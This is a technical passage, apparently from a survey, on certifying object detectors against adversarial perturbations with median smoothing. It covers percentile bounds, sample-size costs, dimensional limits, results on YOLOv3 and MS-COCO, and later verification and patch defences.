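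Chiang and colleagues tested how loose their bound was by attacking their best smoothed object detector with Dense Adversary Generation, which targets the part of a detector that assigns labels. The attack reduced recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, by only 1.1%. The certificate allowed a much larger drop, from 20.9% recall to a guaranteed 11.4% at the strictest confidence setting. They conclude that the bound is probably quite loose.

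The attack may have been too weak to settle this, since it took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies. Salman and colleagues found that their attack on smoothed classifiers kept improving until they used about 128 copies, and that with one copy it did worse than an ordinary attack on the base model. Some of the looseness must also come from how a detector combines its outputs. The certificate for a box assumes that all four coordinates can reach their least favourable limits together, but the perturbation that moves the left edge furthest may do little to the right edge.

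### Reading the bound from the received input

As with votes, a certificate computed at a received input x′ = x + δ also covers the clean x, because the way back is the perturbation −δ, which has the same size. For percentiles, this gives

h_{p_low}(x′) ≤ h_p(x) ≤ h_{p_high}(x′).

If the model's predictions on noisy copies of a received image place the edge of a box near pixel 320, with a standard deviation of 5, the median for the clean image was between 313 and 327. If the upper limit for a received input is below an alarm threshold, the clean input's median was also below the threshold. Both statements hold only if the attacker's perturbation was within the budget.

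The limits at x′ generally differ from those at x because the noisy outputs differ. An attacker can choose a perturbation that makes the outputs at x′ more scattered, which would make the limits wider and less useful, but still correct.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls the set of possible clean inputs the "inverse ball". For l2 perturbations, it has the same shape as the set of possible attacks, but this isn't true for every kind of perturbation. If an attacker can insert words into a text, for example, recovering the original means deleting words, so a certificate computed at the received text must cover deletions.

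*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) uses the bound in both directions. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers and uses held-out examples to decide how large the set must be to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The held-out examples are clean, so a defender can calculate in advance how far an attack could lower their scores. Alternatively, when a test input arrives, the defender can calculate from it what its clean score could have been.

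### Budgets for each pixel value

Many attacks limit the change to each value instead of the total change to the image. The l∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any single value, so an l∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 brightness steps. Under an l∞ budget of c, the l2 norm is largest when all d values change by c, which gives c√d. A guarantee for l2 perturbations up to that size therefore covers the whole l∞ budget.

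An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is 55.4, so a budget of 8/255 per value allows an l2 perturbation of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.25, ε/σ is almost 7, and fewer than two noisy outputs in a trillion lie beyond each limit on the median. Percentiles this extreme can't be estimated by sampling in practice, so more noise is needed. The last column of this table gives the noise level that keeps the limits at the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles.

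| Image | Change allowed per value | l2 size | σ needed for ε/σ = 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour | 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.21 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 1/255 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 8/255 | 12.2 | 8.5 |

In the last three rows, the typical noise on a pixel is larger than the difference between black and white.

For small budgets the conversion works quite well. Salman and colleagues used it to certify 68.2% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, against changes of up to 2/255 per value. The best earlier result they list for this budget was 63.8%. But most of the perturbations in the l2 ball exceed the l∞ budget, so the converted guarantee also covers many changes the attacker is not allowed to make.

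Cohen and colleagues show that if a defender knows only the vote shares, the set of perturbations that Gaussian smoothing can certify is exactly an l2 ball. Other noise distributions give other shapes, and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) calculates worst-case shares for many of these distributions. The proof for percentiles would work with any of them, because it uses the Gaussian noise only to bound the share.

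Among the noise distributions tested, uniform noise on a cube did best for perturbations bounded in the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. At radius 1.0 it certified 49% of ImageNet images, compared with 40% for an earlier method with Laplace noise. No distribution tested beat the Gaussian for perturbations bounded in the l2 norm. For the l∞ norm, spherically symmetric noise, such as the Gaussian, did better than cube-shaped noise.

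### The limit in high dimension

Yang and colleagues also proved that if the certificate uses only vote shares, no choice of noise can avoid the loss for l∞ budgets. They require a smoothing method with certified radius R to meet two conditions.

- **Robustness:** If a class has a vote share of at least 1/2 + s at some input, it must keep at least half the votes at every input within distance R.
- **Accuracy:** For any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more, some base classifier must have vote shares that differ by at least ℓ between them. Otherwise the noise has made the two inputs practically indistinguishable.

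The distance may be any l_k norm, which is the k-th root of the sum of the k-th powers of the absolute changes. If s is small enough compared with ℓ, then

R ≤ C · min(1, d^(1/k − 1/2)),

where C depends on s and ℓ but not on the number of values d. For k = 1 and k = 2, the radius can stay constant as inputs grow. For l∞ it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which is 1/55 for the smaller image in the table and 1/388 for the larger one. Gaussian noise achieves these rates up to a constant factor.

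The proof treats smoothing as a map from each input to a distribution of noisy copies. Together, the two requirements force this map to approximately preserve distances, where the distance between two distributions is measured by how well a classifier can tell them apart. Cotype, a classical property of normed spaces, limits how faithfully such a map can represent each norm. The theorem also covers methods that use a different noise distribution for every input.

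The theorem also applies to median smoothing, because the median and the majority vote agree for two classes coded 0 and 1. If a percentile bound held for every model at a larger l∞ radius than the theorem allows, it would also certify the majority vote at that radius, contradicting the theorem.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a wide range of common noise distributions. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that for l2 budgets too, the noise is much larger than the radius it can certify. For an input with a million values, the noise has an l2 size of about 1,000σ, but a vote over 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most about 4σ. According to *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022), the impossibility results suggest that smoothing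 is "a doomed method" for high-dimensional problems.

The theorem seems too pessimistic for photographs. For l∞, its accuracy requirement means that the noise must not hide a change from 0 to 1 in a single colour value, though Yang and colleagues call this requirement very mild. At σ = 8.5, even the best classifier could tell whether one such value was 0 or 1 only 52% of the time. But recognising a dog doesn't depend on one value. Cohen and colleagues note that larger versions of a picture tolerate more noise before their content disappears. If σ can double whenever the width and height double, the certified l2 radius also doubles. So does √d, so the allowed change per value stays the same. The theorem is a greater obstacle for inputs in which each value carries separate information.

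Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base classifier than its vote shares. They cite an algorithm that does this by computing many moments of the classifier, but it runs 100 times slower than methods that use only vote shares.

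## Computing the bound from a finite sample

The limits on the median are percentiles of the model's output over every possible draw of noise. As with vote shares, a defender has to estimate them from a finite number of noisy copies. The 92.5th percentile of 2,000 outputs falls below the true 92.5th percentile about half the time, so the defender has to use a somewhat higher-ranked output as the upper limit. The binomial distribution determines how much higher the rank must be.

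### The procedure

The algorithm of Chiang and colleagues works as follows for a model with one numerical output.

1. Compute the two required percentiles, Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).
2. From these, the number of copies n and the chosen confidence, find two positions in a sorted list, q_l and q_u.
3. Add fresh noise to n copies of the input and run the model on each.
4. Sort the outputs into order statistics K_1 ≤ K_2 ≤ … ≤ K_n, so that K_q is the q-th smallest.
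5. Return the middle output as the prediction, K_{q_l} as the lower limit and K_{q_u} as the upper limit.

The positions don't depend on the outputs, so a defender can work them out once and use them for every input. For majority voting, Lin and colleagues describe the usual practice of drawing a small pilot sample to find the leading class and then a much larger one to bound its share. Median smoothing needs no pilot sample, but the defender must fix the percentile before seeing the outputs. If the defender looked at the outputs and then chose the percentile with the narrowest limits, the stated confidence would no longer be reliable.

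### The binomial formula

Let t be the true p-th percentile of the noisy outputs, and suppose for now that the outputs are continuous. Each output falls below t with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly j of the n outputs fall below t is therefore C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.

The q-th smallest output is at or above t exactly when no more than q − 1 outputs fall below t. Adding up those cases gives

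P(K_q ≥ t) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), summed from j = 0 to q − 1.

With three copies and p = 50%, for example, the largest output is at or above the true median unless all three outputs fall below it, so the probability is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. For the upper limit, the defender uses the smallest q whose probability reaches the chosen confidence.

The bound still holds when discrete outputs produce ties. The chance of an output falling strictly below the overlined percentile is then at most p, so the real confidence is at least what the formula gives. The lower limit follows by counting from the other end of the list. For the median, q_l = n + 1 − q_u by symmetry.

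Chiang and colleagues print a slightly different formula. They correctly add up the probabilities that t lies between K_{i−1} and K_i. This happens when i − 1 outputs fall below t, but their formula uses the probability for i, so their sum runs from 1 to q instead of from 0 to q − 1. The missing term for zero is negligible in large samples, but the extra term for q overstates the confidence.

The main experiments use n = 2,000, a confidence of 99.999% and an upper percentile of 92.5%. On average, 1,850 outputs fall below the true percentile. The correct formula gives position 1,899, with a failure chance of 7.4 in a million. The printed sum gives position 1,898, where the failure chance is 11.3 in a million, slightly above the target of 10. By symmetry, the lower limit is the 102nd smallest output.

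A shift of one place hardly matters with 2,000 copies, but it can matter when there are few. For q = n, the printed sum is almost exactly 1 whatever the budget, which wrongly implies that the largest output is a safe upper limit for any percentile. With 25 copies and ε/σ = 2, the true confidence in that limit is 44%.

### What the finite sample costs in width

Position 1,899 is the 95th percentile of the sample, whereas the bound could use the 92.5th if the sample were infinite. In the running example of a box edge near pixel 320, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the finite sample widens the limits from about 7.2 pixels on either side to about 8.2. An infinite sample would give roughly the same width for a budget of 0.41 instead of 0.36.

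The gap shrinks slowly as the number of copies n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With 1,000 copies the upper limit is the 96th percentile of the sample, and with 10,000 it is the 93.6th. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024) plot this gap in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* for a network that chooses a noise level for each image. They use 1,000 copies and a failure chance of one in 100,000.

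Confidence costs much less than precision. Lowering it from 99.999% to 99.9% with 2,000 copies moves the upper position only from 1,899 to 1,886.

### The largest radius a sample can certify

As the budget grows, the required percentile approaches 100% and the position moves towards the end of the list. The last usable position is the largest output, K_n. It fails as an upper limit only if all n outputs fall below the true percentile, which has probability p^n. If β is the allowed failure chance, p can be at most β^(1/n), and since p = Φ(ε/σ), the largest budget is

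ε_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(β^(1/n)).

For 2,000 copies and β = 0.00001, β^(1/n) is 0.9943 and the largest budget is 2.53σ, which is a perturbation of size 0.63 when σ = 0.25. For 25 copies and β = 0.001 (99.9% confidence), the largest budget is only 0.70σ.

| Noisy copies | Largest budget at 99.9% confidence | Largest budget at 99.999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70σ | 0.33σ |
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.23σ |
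| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.28σ |
| 2,000 | 2.70σ | 2.53σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 3.05σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.68σ |

Beyond this budget, the sample gives no upper limit. Chiang and colleagues handle this case by adding an artificial output, K_{n+1} = ∞, to the end of the list. They also add K_0 = 0 at the start, which suits pixel coordinates, but a model that can output negative numbers needs K_0 = −∞.

Sampling more is an inefficient way to reach larger budgets, because doubling the maximum of 2.53σ would take over 50 million copies. Raising σ increases the maximum in proportion but makes the inputs noisier. A defender also has reason to stay well below the maximum, because the upper limit there is the single largest output, and one extreme output can make it useless.

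The certified radius has the same upper limit under voting. The usual bound on a vote share, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is computed from the same binomial sums. If all n = 2,000 copies vote for one class, the lower bound on its share is again β^(1/n), so the certified radius is at most 2.53σ.

### When the certificate itself fails

The 7.4 in a million is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise puts the upper limit below the true percentile. The lower limit has the same chance of failing, so the chance that either fails is at most 15 in a million. A failure doesn't automatically help an attacker, because the failed limit is usually only slightly too tight, and exploiting it would take a model and a perturbation close to the worst case of the proof.

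The calculation requires noise that the attacker cannot predict. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explicitly assumes that the defender draws new noise for every query, after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. If the defender reused 2,000 fixed noise patterns and the attacker knew them, the attacker could search for a perturbation that works against those patterns.

Drawing fresh noise for each query also lets an attacker try again by resubmitting the same input. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a million queries would produce about ten failures on average.

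### The deployed median is also an estimate

The certificate bounds the true median over all possible noise. A deployed system outputs the median of a finite sample, in this case the 1,000th of 2,000 sorted outputs, which the proof does not cover.

The difference matters most when an attacker has pushed the true median up to its limit, because the sample median then lands above the limit about half the time. With the position at 1,899, the computed limit is normally further out than it needs to be, and this margin covers most of the error. In the worst case for the running settings, the deployed median of an attacked input has roughly a one in 10,000 chance, by a normal approximation, of exceeding the upper limit computed at the clean input. This is more than ten times the certificate's failure chance.

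A defender can get a guarantee for the deployed number, which is the 1,000th of 2,000 sorted outputs, by treating it as an uncertain percentile. With 99.999% confidence, it is below the true 54.7th percentile of the outputs for the attacked input. The lemma limits that percentile to the 94th percentile of the outputs for the clean input, and the binomial formula gives about the 96th percentile of the clean sample as a safe estimate of that 94th percentile. In the running example, the upper limit rises from 8.2 to about 8.9 pixels above the centre, and the total chance that the guarantee fails is at most two in 100,000.

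### Many coordinates and many inputs

Most models return more than one number. Chiang and colleagues certify five numbers for each box, which requires ten limits, a lower and an upper one for each number. The chance that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, or 74 in a million. This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent, so it holds even though all ten limits come from the same noisy copies.

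Suppose every image in the test set of 5,000 had ten boxes. The expected number of images with a faulty limit would then be at most about four (0.074%), which hardly affects an average over the test set. But nobody could claim with any confidence that all 500,000 limits hold at once.

That stronger claim requires only a small change in the upper position. To keep the total chance of failure at one in 100,000, each limit's chance of failure can be no more than one in 50 billion. This moves the upper position from 1,899 to 1,922, which is the 96th percentile of the sample.

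The same problem arises when a classifier labels every pixel of a picture. Fischer, in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, uses established corrections for multiple testing and lets the algorithm abstain on individual pixels while still certifying the rest. Median smoothing could similarly report no bound for a coordinate whose outputs are too scattered.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the share of a sample below a threshold can differ from the true share, with a single margin that holds for all thresholds at once. With 2,000 copies and 99.999% confidence, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, which moves the upper limit out to the 98th percentile of the sample. This limit is looser, but the defender may choose the percentile after seeing the outputs.

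### Cheaper certificates for votes, and what carries over

Sorting takes almost no time, so nearly all the computing time goes into running the model. Chiang and colleagues needed 2,000 runs per image, or ten million for one pass through their test set. Several works from 2026 reduce the computation for voting classifiers, though most of them give up part of the guarantee.

Confidence sequences are bounds that remain valid however often someone checks them, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. In timings by Lin and colleagues, a method of this kind took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5 for the ordinary vote, and certified practically the same share of images at radius 0.5. *RRISE* reports a smaller reduction, with two adaptive methods using on average 5,883 and 7,281 noisy copies per image out of a maximum of 10,000.

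Early stopping also works for numerical outputs when the question is yes-or-no. To check whether a smoothed anomaly score is guaranteed to stay below an alarm threshold, a defender only has to show that more than 92.5% of the noisy outputs are below it. For a steady score far below the threshold, this takes far fewer than 2,000 noisy copies.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the certificate with a quick proxy test. The proxy uses one noisy copy of the input and approves the input if the model's score for the predicted class exceeds a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the researchers run the slower certificate once on each of a few hundred unlabelled images. At most 5% of future inputs will then have a label changed by an attack and still pass the proxy. This limit also holds for perturbed inputs because the calibration includes a smoothing bound.

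On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the full method certified 70.1% of images using 2,000 runs each. The proxy approved 56.1% using 51 runs each, 50 of them to find the label by vote. Running the full certificate only on the images the proxy rejected raised the share approved or certified to 72.4%, but it also raised the average to 829 runs per image. The proxy quickly falls further behind the full method as the radius grows. At 0.5, it approved 29.0% of images, while the full method certified 54.7%.

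The 5% error rate is an average over inputs, so the rate can be higher for a particular class or kind of image. The paper recommends the proxy for uses that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the compute-intensive certificate. The proxy works with any yes-or-no certificate, including one that a median stays below an alarm threshold. It is probably the easiest of these methods to adapt to median smoothing, though someone would have to define a false approval for the new decision and calibrate its rate.

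*RRISE* trains a second network, a surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the image without noise. The training targets come from thousands of noisy copies of each training image. A calibration step finds how much to subtract from the predicted share to get a valid lower bound for most new images. One run of the surrogate replaces 10,000 runs of the base model, and the certified share on four image benchmarks stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the ordinary vote's. Including its preparation, the surrogate saves computation after 50,000 to 100,000 images, or after about 200,000 compared with adaptive sampling.

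This guarantee is considerably weaker. The main comparison uses a confidence of 75% for both the sampled vote and the surrogate, so up to a quarter of the bounds may be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, which is not true of an attacker's images. Even a correct bound shows only that the smoothed classifier is constant around the image, so an attacker could still change the surrogate's answer.

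A surrogate for median smoothing would predict the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles instead of vote shares, with a calibrated margin added to each. The resulting limits would be reliable on average for ordinary inputs. They would have no guarantee for received inputs that may already be adversarial, which are the inputs that matter for detecting attacks.

Lin and colleagues derive an analytic approximation by treating the network as linear near the input. Gaussian noise then produces approximately Gaussian class scores, which they convert into a distribution over class probabilities that can be sampled quickly. For one network, this cut the time per image on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

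Their own results suggest that the approximation can be badly wrong. On CIFAR-10, for classifiers trained without noise, it certified 81.1% of images at radius 0.5, while the vote over real noisy copies certified 0.8%. At radius 0 the figures were 85.4% and 8.4%. If both sets of figures come from the same base classifier, as the set-up suggests, then for most images the method certifies a majority that doesn't occur among the actual noisy copies. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 norm of about 28.

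The same shortcut is even simpler for a numerical output. A linear model's limits are f(x) ± ε‖w‖, so replacing w with the model's gradient at x gives approximate limits of f(x) ± ε‖∇f(x)‖, which take one forward and one backward pass to compute. These limits only estimate how far a small step along the gradient would move the base model's output, and they do not bound the smoothed median.

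## Certifying the boxes of an object detector

Median smoothing needs a model that returns the same quantities, in the same order, for every noisy copy of the input. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and an objectness score, which measures the detector's confidence that the box contains something. The list may have three boxes for one noisy copy and five for the next, in a different order. Chiang and colleagues designed much of their smoothed detector to turn these lists into numbers with meaningful medians.

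A detector first proposes far more boxes than there are objects and discards those with an objectness score below a threshold. It then keeps the highest-scoring box, removes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. This last stage, called non-maximum suppression, is difficult to analyse mathematically, but the percentile lemma holds for any base model, so Chiang and colleagues treat the whole process as part of f.

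### From a list of boxes to numbered slots

The procedure for each noisy copy of an image is as follows.

1. Remove most of the noise with a denoiser, a separate network trained for that purpose.
2. Run the unmodified detector on the result.
3. Divide the boxes into bins by class label, by position on a 3 × 3 grid, or by both.
4. Sort the boxes in each bin, either by objectness or by the position of their centres, and write them into numbered slots. Each slot holds five numbers: the left, top, right and bottom edges and the label.
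5. Fill the unused slots with ∞.

Running the detector on 2,000 noisy copies of an image gives 2,000 values for each of the five numbers in a slot. The smoothed detector computes the median and limits for each number separately.

Infinite values go to the end of the sorted list, so if the detector fills a slot in fewer than half of the copies, the median is ∞ and the smoothed detector returns no box there. For the upper limit to be finite with the settings of the main experiments, the detector must fill the slot in about 95% of the copies.

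The bins keep an unreliable detection from affecting the certificates of objects in other bins. Suppose two cars share a bin, with left edges at pixels 100 and 300, and the detector misses the first car in 10% of the copies. In those copies the second car moves into the first slot and the second slot is empty. The upper limit becomes 300 for the first slot and ∞ for the second. Neither car gets a useful certificate, although the detector found the second one every time. If the cars are in different grid cells, they are in different bins, and the second car keeps its certificate.

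A grid also creates a problem when the centre of a box lies almost exactly on a border between cells, because small shifts put the box in one cell for some copies and in the neighbouring cell for others. Neither slot is then full in 95% of the copies. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a learned method might convert boxes to numbers better than their hand-made rules.

Taking the median of each number separately can produce a box that the detector never drew, as an earlier example showed for the edges, and can even combine different objects. Suppose the classes are numbered in the order cat, dog, horse, and the same slot holds a cat with its left edge at 300 in 40% of the copies, a horse at 200 in 35% and a dog at 100 in 25%. The median label is "dog" and the median left edge is 200, so the output is a dog with the horse's left edge. Binning by label prevents this mixture. The guarantee still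 holds for a slot that mixes objects, but its limits are too wide to be useful, and the box may be wrong even when nobody has attacked the image. Center smoothing, a later method, summarises the output as a whole instead.

### When a box counts as certified

To evaluate the certificates, Chiang and colleagues calculate the worst fit each box could have with the true one after an attack. They measure fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A box counts as certifiably correct if its label is certified and its lowest possible IoU with the true box is above 0.5.

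The IoU rises as an edge moves towards its true position and falls once the edge has passed it. The worst position of each edge is therefore at one end of its certified interval, wherever the other edges are. Four intervals with two ends each give 16 combinations, and the procedure takes the smallest IoU among them as the worst case. If the lower limit of the right edge is no greater than the upper limit of the left edge, the box could shrink to nothing, so the worst IoU is 0. The same applies to the top and bottom edges.

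Small objects are less likely to pass this test. In the running example, the finite-sample limits lie about 8.2 pixels on either side of each edge. If the median box matches a true square of 100 by 100 pixels exactly, the worst of the 16 boxes has all four edges pulled inwards and an IoU of 0.70. For a square of 30 by 30 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.21. A square needs sides of at least 56 pixels to pass.

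The test also needs the true boxes, which are available only for a labelled test set. In ordinary use, the smoothed detector can bound how far an attack could move each edge, but it cannot determine whether the original box was in the right place.

Besides recall, the evaluation uses precision, which is normally the share of returned boxes that are correct. The certified versions are

certified recall = certifiably correct boxes / real objects

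certified precision = certifiably correct boxes / largest possible number of returned boxes.

The denominator of certified precision has to include every slot that an attack could fill. These are the slots with a finite lower limit, which the detector fills in a little over 5% or more of the noisy copies. A false box that appears in about 7% of the copies therefore lowers the certified precision, while a real object must appear in about 95% of them to raise it.

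Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the objectness threshold changes. The threshold is part of the base model here, so each threshold gives a different smoothed detector with its own certificates. Chiang and colleagues evaluated five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8 and added up the area under the resulting steps, which gives a lower bound on the true certified AP.

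### The results of 2020

The main experiments tested YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, on 5,000 images from MS-COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They used the detector without retraining it, at a noise level of σ = 0.25 and a budget of ε = 0.36. Without smoothing, YOLOv3 had an AP of 48.66%. The best smoothed version had an AP of about 32% without an attack and a certified AP of about 4.2%.

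The following table gives the results with boxes sorted by location.

| Binning | AP with denoiser | Certified AP with denoiser | AP without denoiser | Certified AP without denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.51% | 1.24% | 5.85% | 0.14% |
| By label | 29.75% | 3.32% | 8.58% | 0.32% |
| By location | 28.90% | 2.67% | 8.03% | 0.32% |
| By both | 32.04% | 4.18% | 9.49% | 0.44% |

The denoiser made the largest difference, because YOLOv3 had not been trained on such noisy images. Using both kinds of bin more than tripled the certified AP. Sorting by objectness instead of location gave slightly worse results with both kinds of bin, at 30.32% and 3.97%, but a higher certified AP with location bins alone, at 3.23% instead of 2.67%.

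The share of objects with a guarantee is larger than the certified AP of 4.2%. At a threshold of 0.8, the certified recall was 11.4% and the certified precision 29.7%. The step method applies that precision to every recall level below 11.4%, which contributes 3.4 of the 4.2 points. Adding a stricter threshold, such as 0.95, could only have increased the measured area. But most objects had no guarantee, since the certified recall was no higher than about 16% at any of the five thresholds, in any configuration.

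Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them, had higher APs than YOLOv3 before smoothing, at 51.28% and 50.47%, but they did not give better certificates. Smoothing reduced their APs to 30.53% and 29.89%, and their certified APs were only 1.67% and 1.54%. Chiang and colleagues call the result surprising but do not explain it.

They also varied the budget, using only the first 500 images and a threshold of 0.8. The last column shows the number of returned boxes per 100 real objects, calculated by dividing recall by precision.

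| Budget ε | Certified precision | Certified recall | Most boxes possible per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (ordinary precision and recall) | 89.30% | 16.07% | 18 |
| 0.10 | 63.13% | 13.46% | 21 |
| 0.25 | 41.39% | 10.79% | 26 |
| 0.36 | 28.86% | 9.10% | 32 |
| 0.50 | 15.82% | 6.78% | 43 |

At a budget of 0.10, 84% of the objects that the smoothed detector finds keep a guarantee, and at 0.50, 42% do. Precision falls faster because the certificate must also allow for more false boxes. The count of slots in the last column rises with the budget, so it must include slots that an attack could fill. The paper describes the counted slots as "certifiably non-empty", but the number of slots that are certain to stay full would shrink as the budget grows.

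These figures are now six years old. Diffusion denoisers and stronger base models have since improved the certificates of classifiers considerably. They would probably help detectors too, though perhaps less. *Beyond Classification* tested a diffusion denoiser in front of models for other tasks, without any attack. Strong noise reduced the quality of segmentation, which labels every pixel, from 79.3% to 61.3%, and raised the error in depth estimation from 0.55 to 0.79. Weak noise did almost no harm. If the diffusion model used its standard noise schedule, the strong setting corresponds to a σ of about 1 and the weak one to about 0.02. A σ of 0.25 lies between them and was not tested.

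### A loose certificate or a weak attack

When Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed detector with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), recall fell by only 1.1%, a small part of the drop the certificate allowed. Either the certified bound is much too loose, or a perturbation of the same size can do much more damage than DAG did.

There are good reasons to think the certificate is pessimistic. If the detector finds an object in 90% of the noisy copies, the smoothed detector returns it reliably, because the median needs only half of the copies, but the object gets no certificate. An attacker has to push the object's share below 50% to make it disappear. By the formula for worst-case shares, a perturbation of 0.32 could do this, which is within the budget of 0.36, but only in the worst case of the proof, which is unlikely for a real detector. The 16-corner test adds a further worst case.

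The attack was also weak. It used few steps and rough gradients, and because DAG targets labels, it doesn't directly test how far the box edges can move. The reported result covers only recall, so it would not reveal an attack that added false boxes. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, tested their own detectors with 100 steps of DAG instead of 20 so that the attack would use its whole budget. They also ran separate attacks that make objects vanish, create false objects or change labels.

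The choice of attack can determine how robust a defence appears. In *Beyond Classification*, a standard attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier with weak denoising to 46.3%, and an attack that also transforms the image at random in each step reduced it to 2.2%. However, none of the attacks had much effect against strong denoising, so a better attack might not have succeeded against the smoothed detector either.

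Chiang and colleagues do not report how the same attack affects plain YOLOv3, so the 1.1% is hard to interpret. A perturbation of size 0.36, spread evenly over a 640 by 480 colour image, changes each value by about a tenth of a brightness step. If the attack would barely have affected the undefended detector, its failure against the smoothed one is weak evidence that smoothing helps.

The certificate is probably loose, for reasons that don't depend on the quality of the attack, but no attack can prove how loose it is. The worst recall an attacker could cause lies somewhere between the certified 11.4% and the roughly 20% that remained under the DAG attack.

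### Guarantees for whole detectors since 2020

None of the later works described here reports a higher certified AP on MS-COCO against arbitrary l2 perturbations. In July 2026 Lébé and colleagues described certified defences for object detection as "still at an early stage". Their detector limits the Lipschitz constant of most of the network, but not of the part that positions the boxes, and it has no certificate. They say a certificate is difficult to obtain because of the matching of boxes by IoU, non-maximum suppression and the prediction of coordinates. Still, when they combined the constraint with adversarial training, AP under attacks not used in training rose by up to 15 points on Pascal VOC, an older benchmark with fewer classes than MS-COCO.

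*COMMIT* (2024) uses median smoothing to certify detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The guarantee covers semantic changes to the scene, meaning transformations with a few parameters, instead of arbitrary changes to pixels. This addresses a weakness of l2 budgets, which are too small to cover even slight movements of an object. The method divides the range of a transformation into small intervals, adds Gaussian noise to both the image and the LiDAR points, and takes medians at one point in each interval.

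Formal verification instead calculates limits on the output layer by layer, so its guarantees hold with certainty and apply to the original detector rather than a smoothed one. Large networks are difficult to verify this way. *VerifIoU* (2024) calculates limits on the IoU for a network that finds a single airport runway in an image. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) extends this to versions of YOLOv3 and two other well-known detectors. Those detectors predict the centre and size of a box instead of its corners, so the search for the worst IoU covers up to 169 candidate boxes instead of 16.

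Brückner and colleagues assume that each image contains one object and leave non-maximum suppression among several objects for later work. They also simplify one type of layer and test 50 images per dataset, because each image can take minutes. In November 2026, the detection benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) was still a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network for extracting visual features. The benchmark counts an image as verified if at least one box still identifies the same object.

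Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, estimate that even basic layer-by-layer bounds for a full YOLO detector could need over 5,000 GB of memory. Their method can handle such detectors, including the recent YOLO11, because it guarantees results only under random noise. It runs the detector on 37,000 random perturbations for each object, estimates the range of its raw outputs, and then proves that non-maximum suppression keeps a correct box for every output in that range. This guarantees, with 98% confidence, that the object is still detected under at least 98% of random perturbations.

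On 100 MS-COCO images, with changes of up to 1/255 per value, the reported rates imply that this method approved about 71% of the objects for the largest YOLO11 model. This figure is not comparable with the 11.4% certified recall of 2020, even though the random noise is larger than the budget of Chiang and colleagues (its l2 size is about 2.5 for an input of 640 by 640 pixels). An attacker doesn't choose a direction at random, and can succeed even if only 2% of directions, or far fewer, work.

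Liu and colleagues also compare their method with median smoothing on 50 images and get slightly tighter limits. At the lower of two noise levels, their lower limits on the IoU differed by 0.42 on average from the worst IoU that an attack found, compared with 0.44 for median smoothing. At the higher level, the average differences were 0.54 and 0.59. We can learn little from this comparison about protection against attackers, because the lower noise level was σ = 1/765, a third of a brightness step. With so little noise, even 100,000 noisy copies could certify only l2 perturbations of up to about 0.005. Liu and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 2/255, or 0.008, would require 3.9 billion copies.

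### Guarantees against patches

Certified detection has made more progress against patch attacks, which can change a small area of the image in any way but nothing outside it. The usual example is a printed sticker. Such attacks far exceed the l2 budgets of median smoothing. The sticker described at the beginning changes the image by almost a hundred times the l2 budget in Chiang and colleagues' main experiments.

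*DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first provable defence against patches that hide objects from a detector. It could certify only about 30% of the objects in Pascal VOC and 10% of those in MS-COCO, even against a single patch that covered 1% of the pixels and was far from the object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), which reports these figures, improved on them by 10 to 40 percentage points, depending on the setting, while losing only about 1% of performance on clean images.

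Their method draws a set of horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, once with each side blanked out. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of the two resulting images contains none of the attacker's pixels, so the patch's contents can't affect the detector's output on that image. The method adds the boxes from the blanked images to those from the full image, leaving out duplicates.

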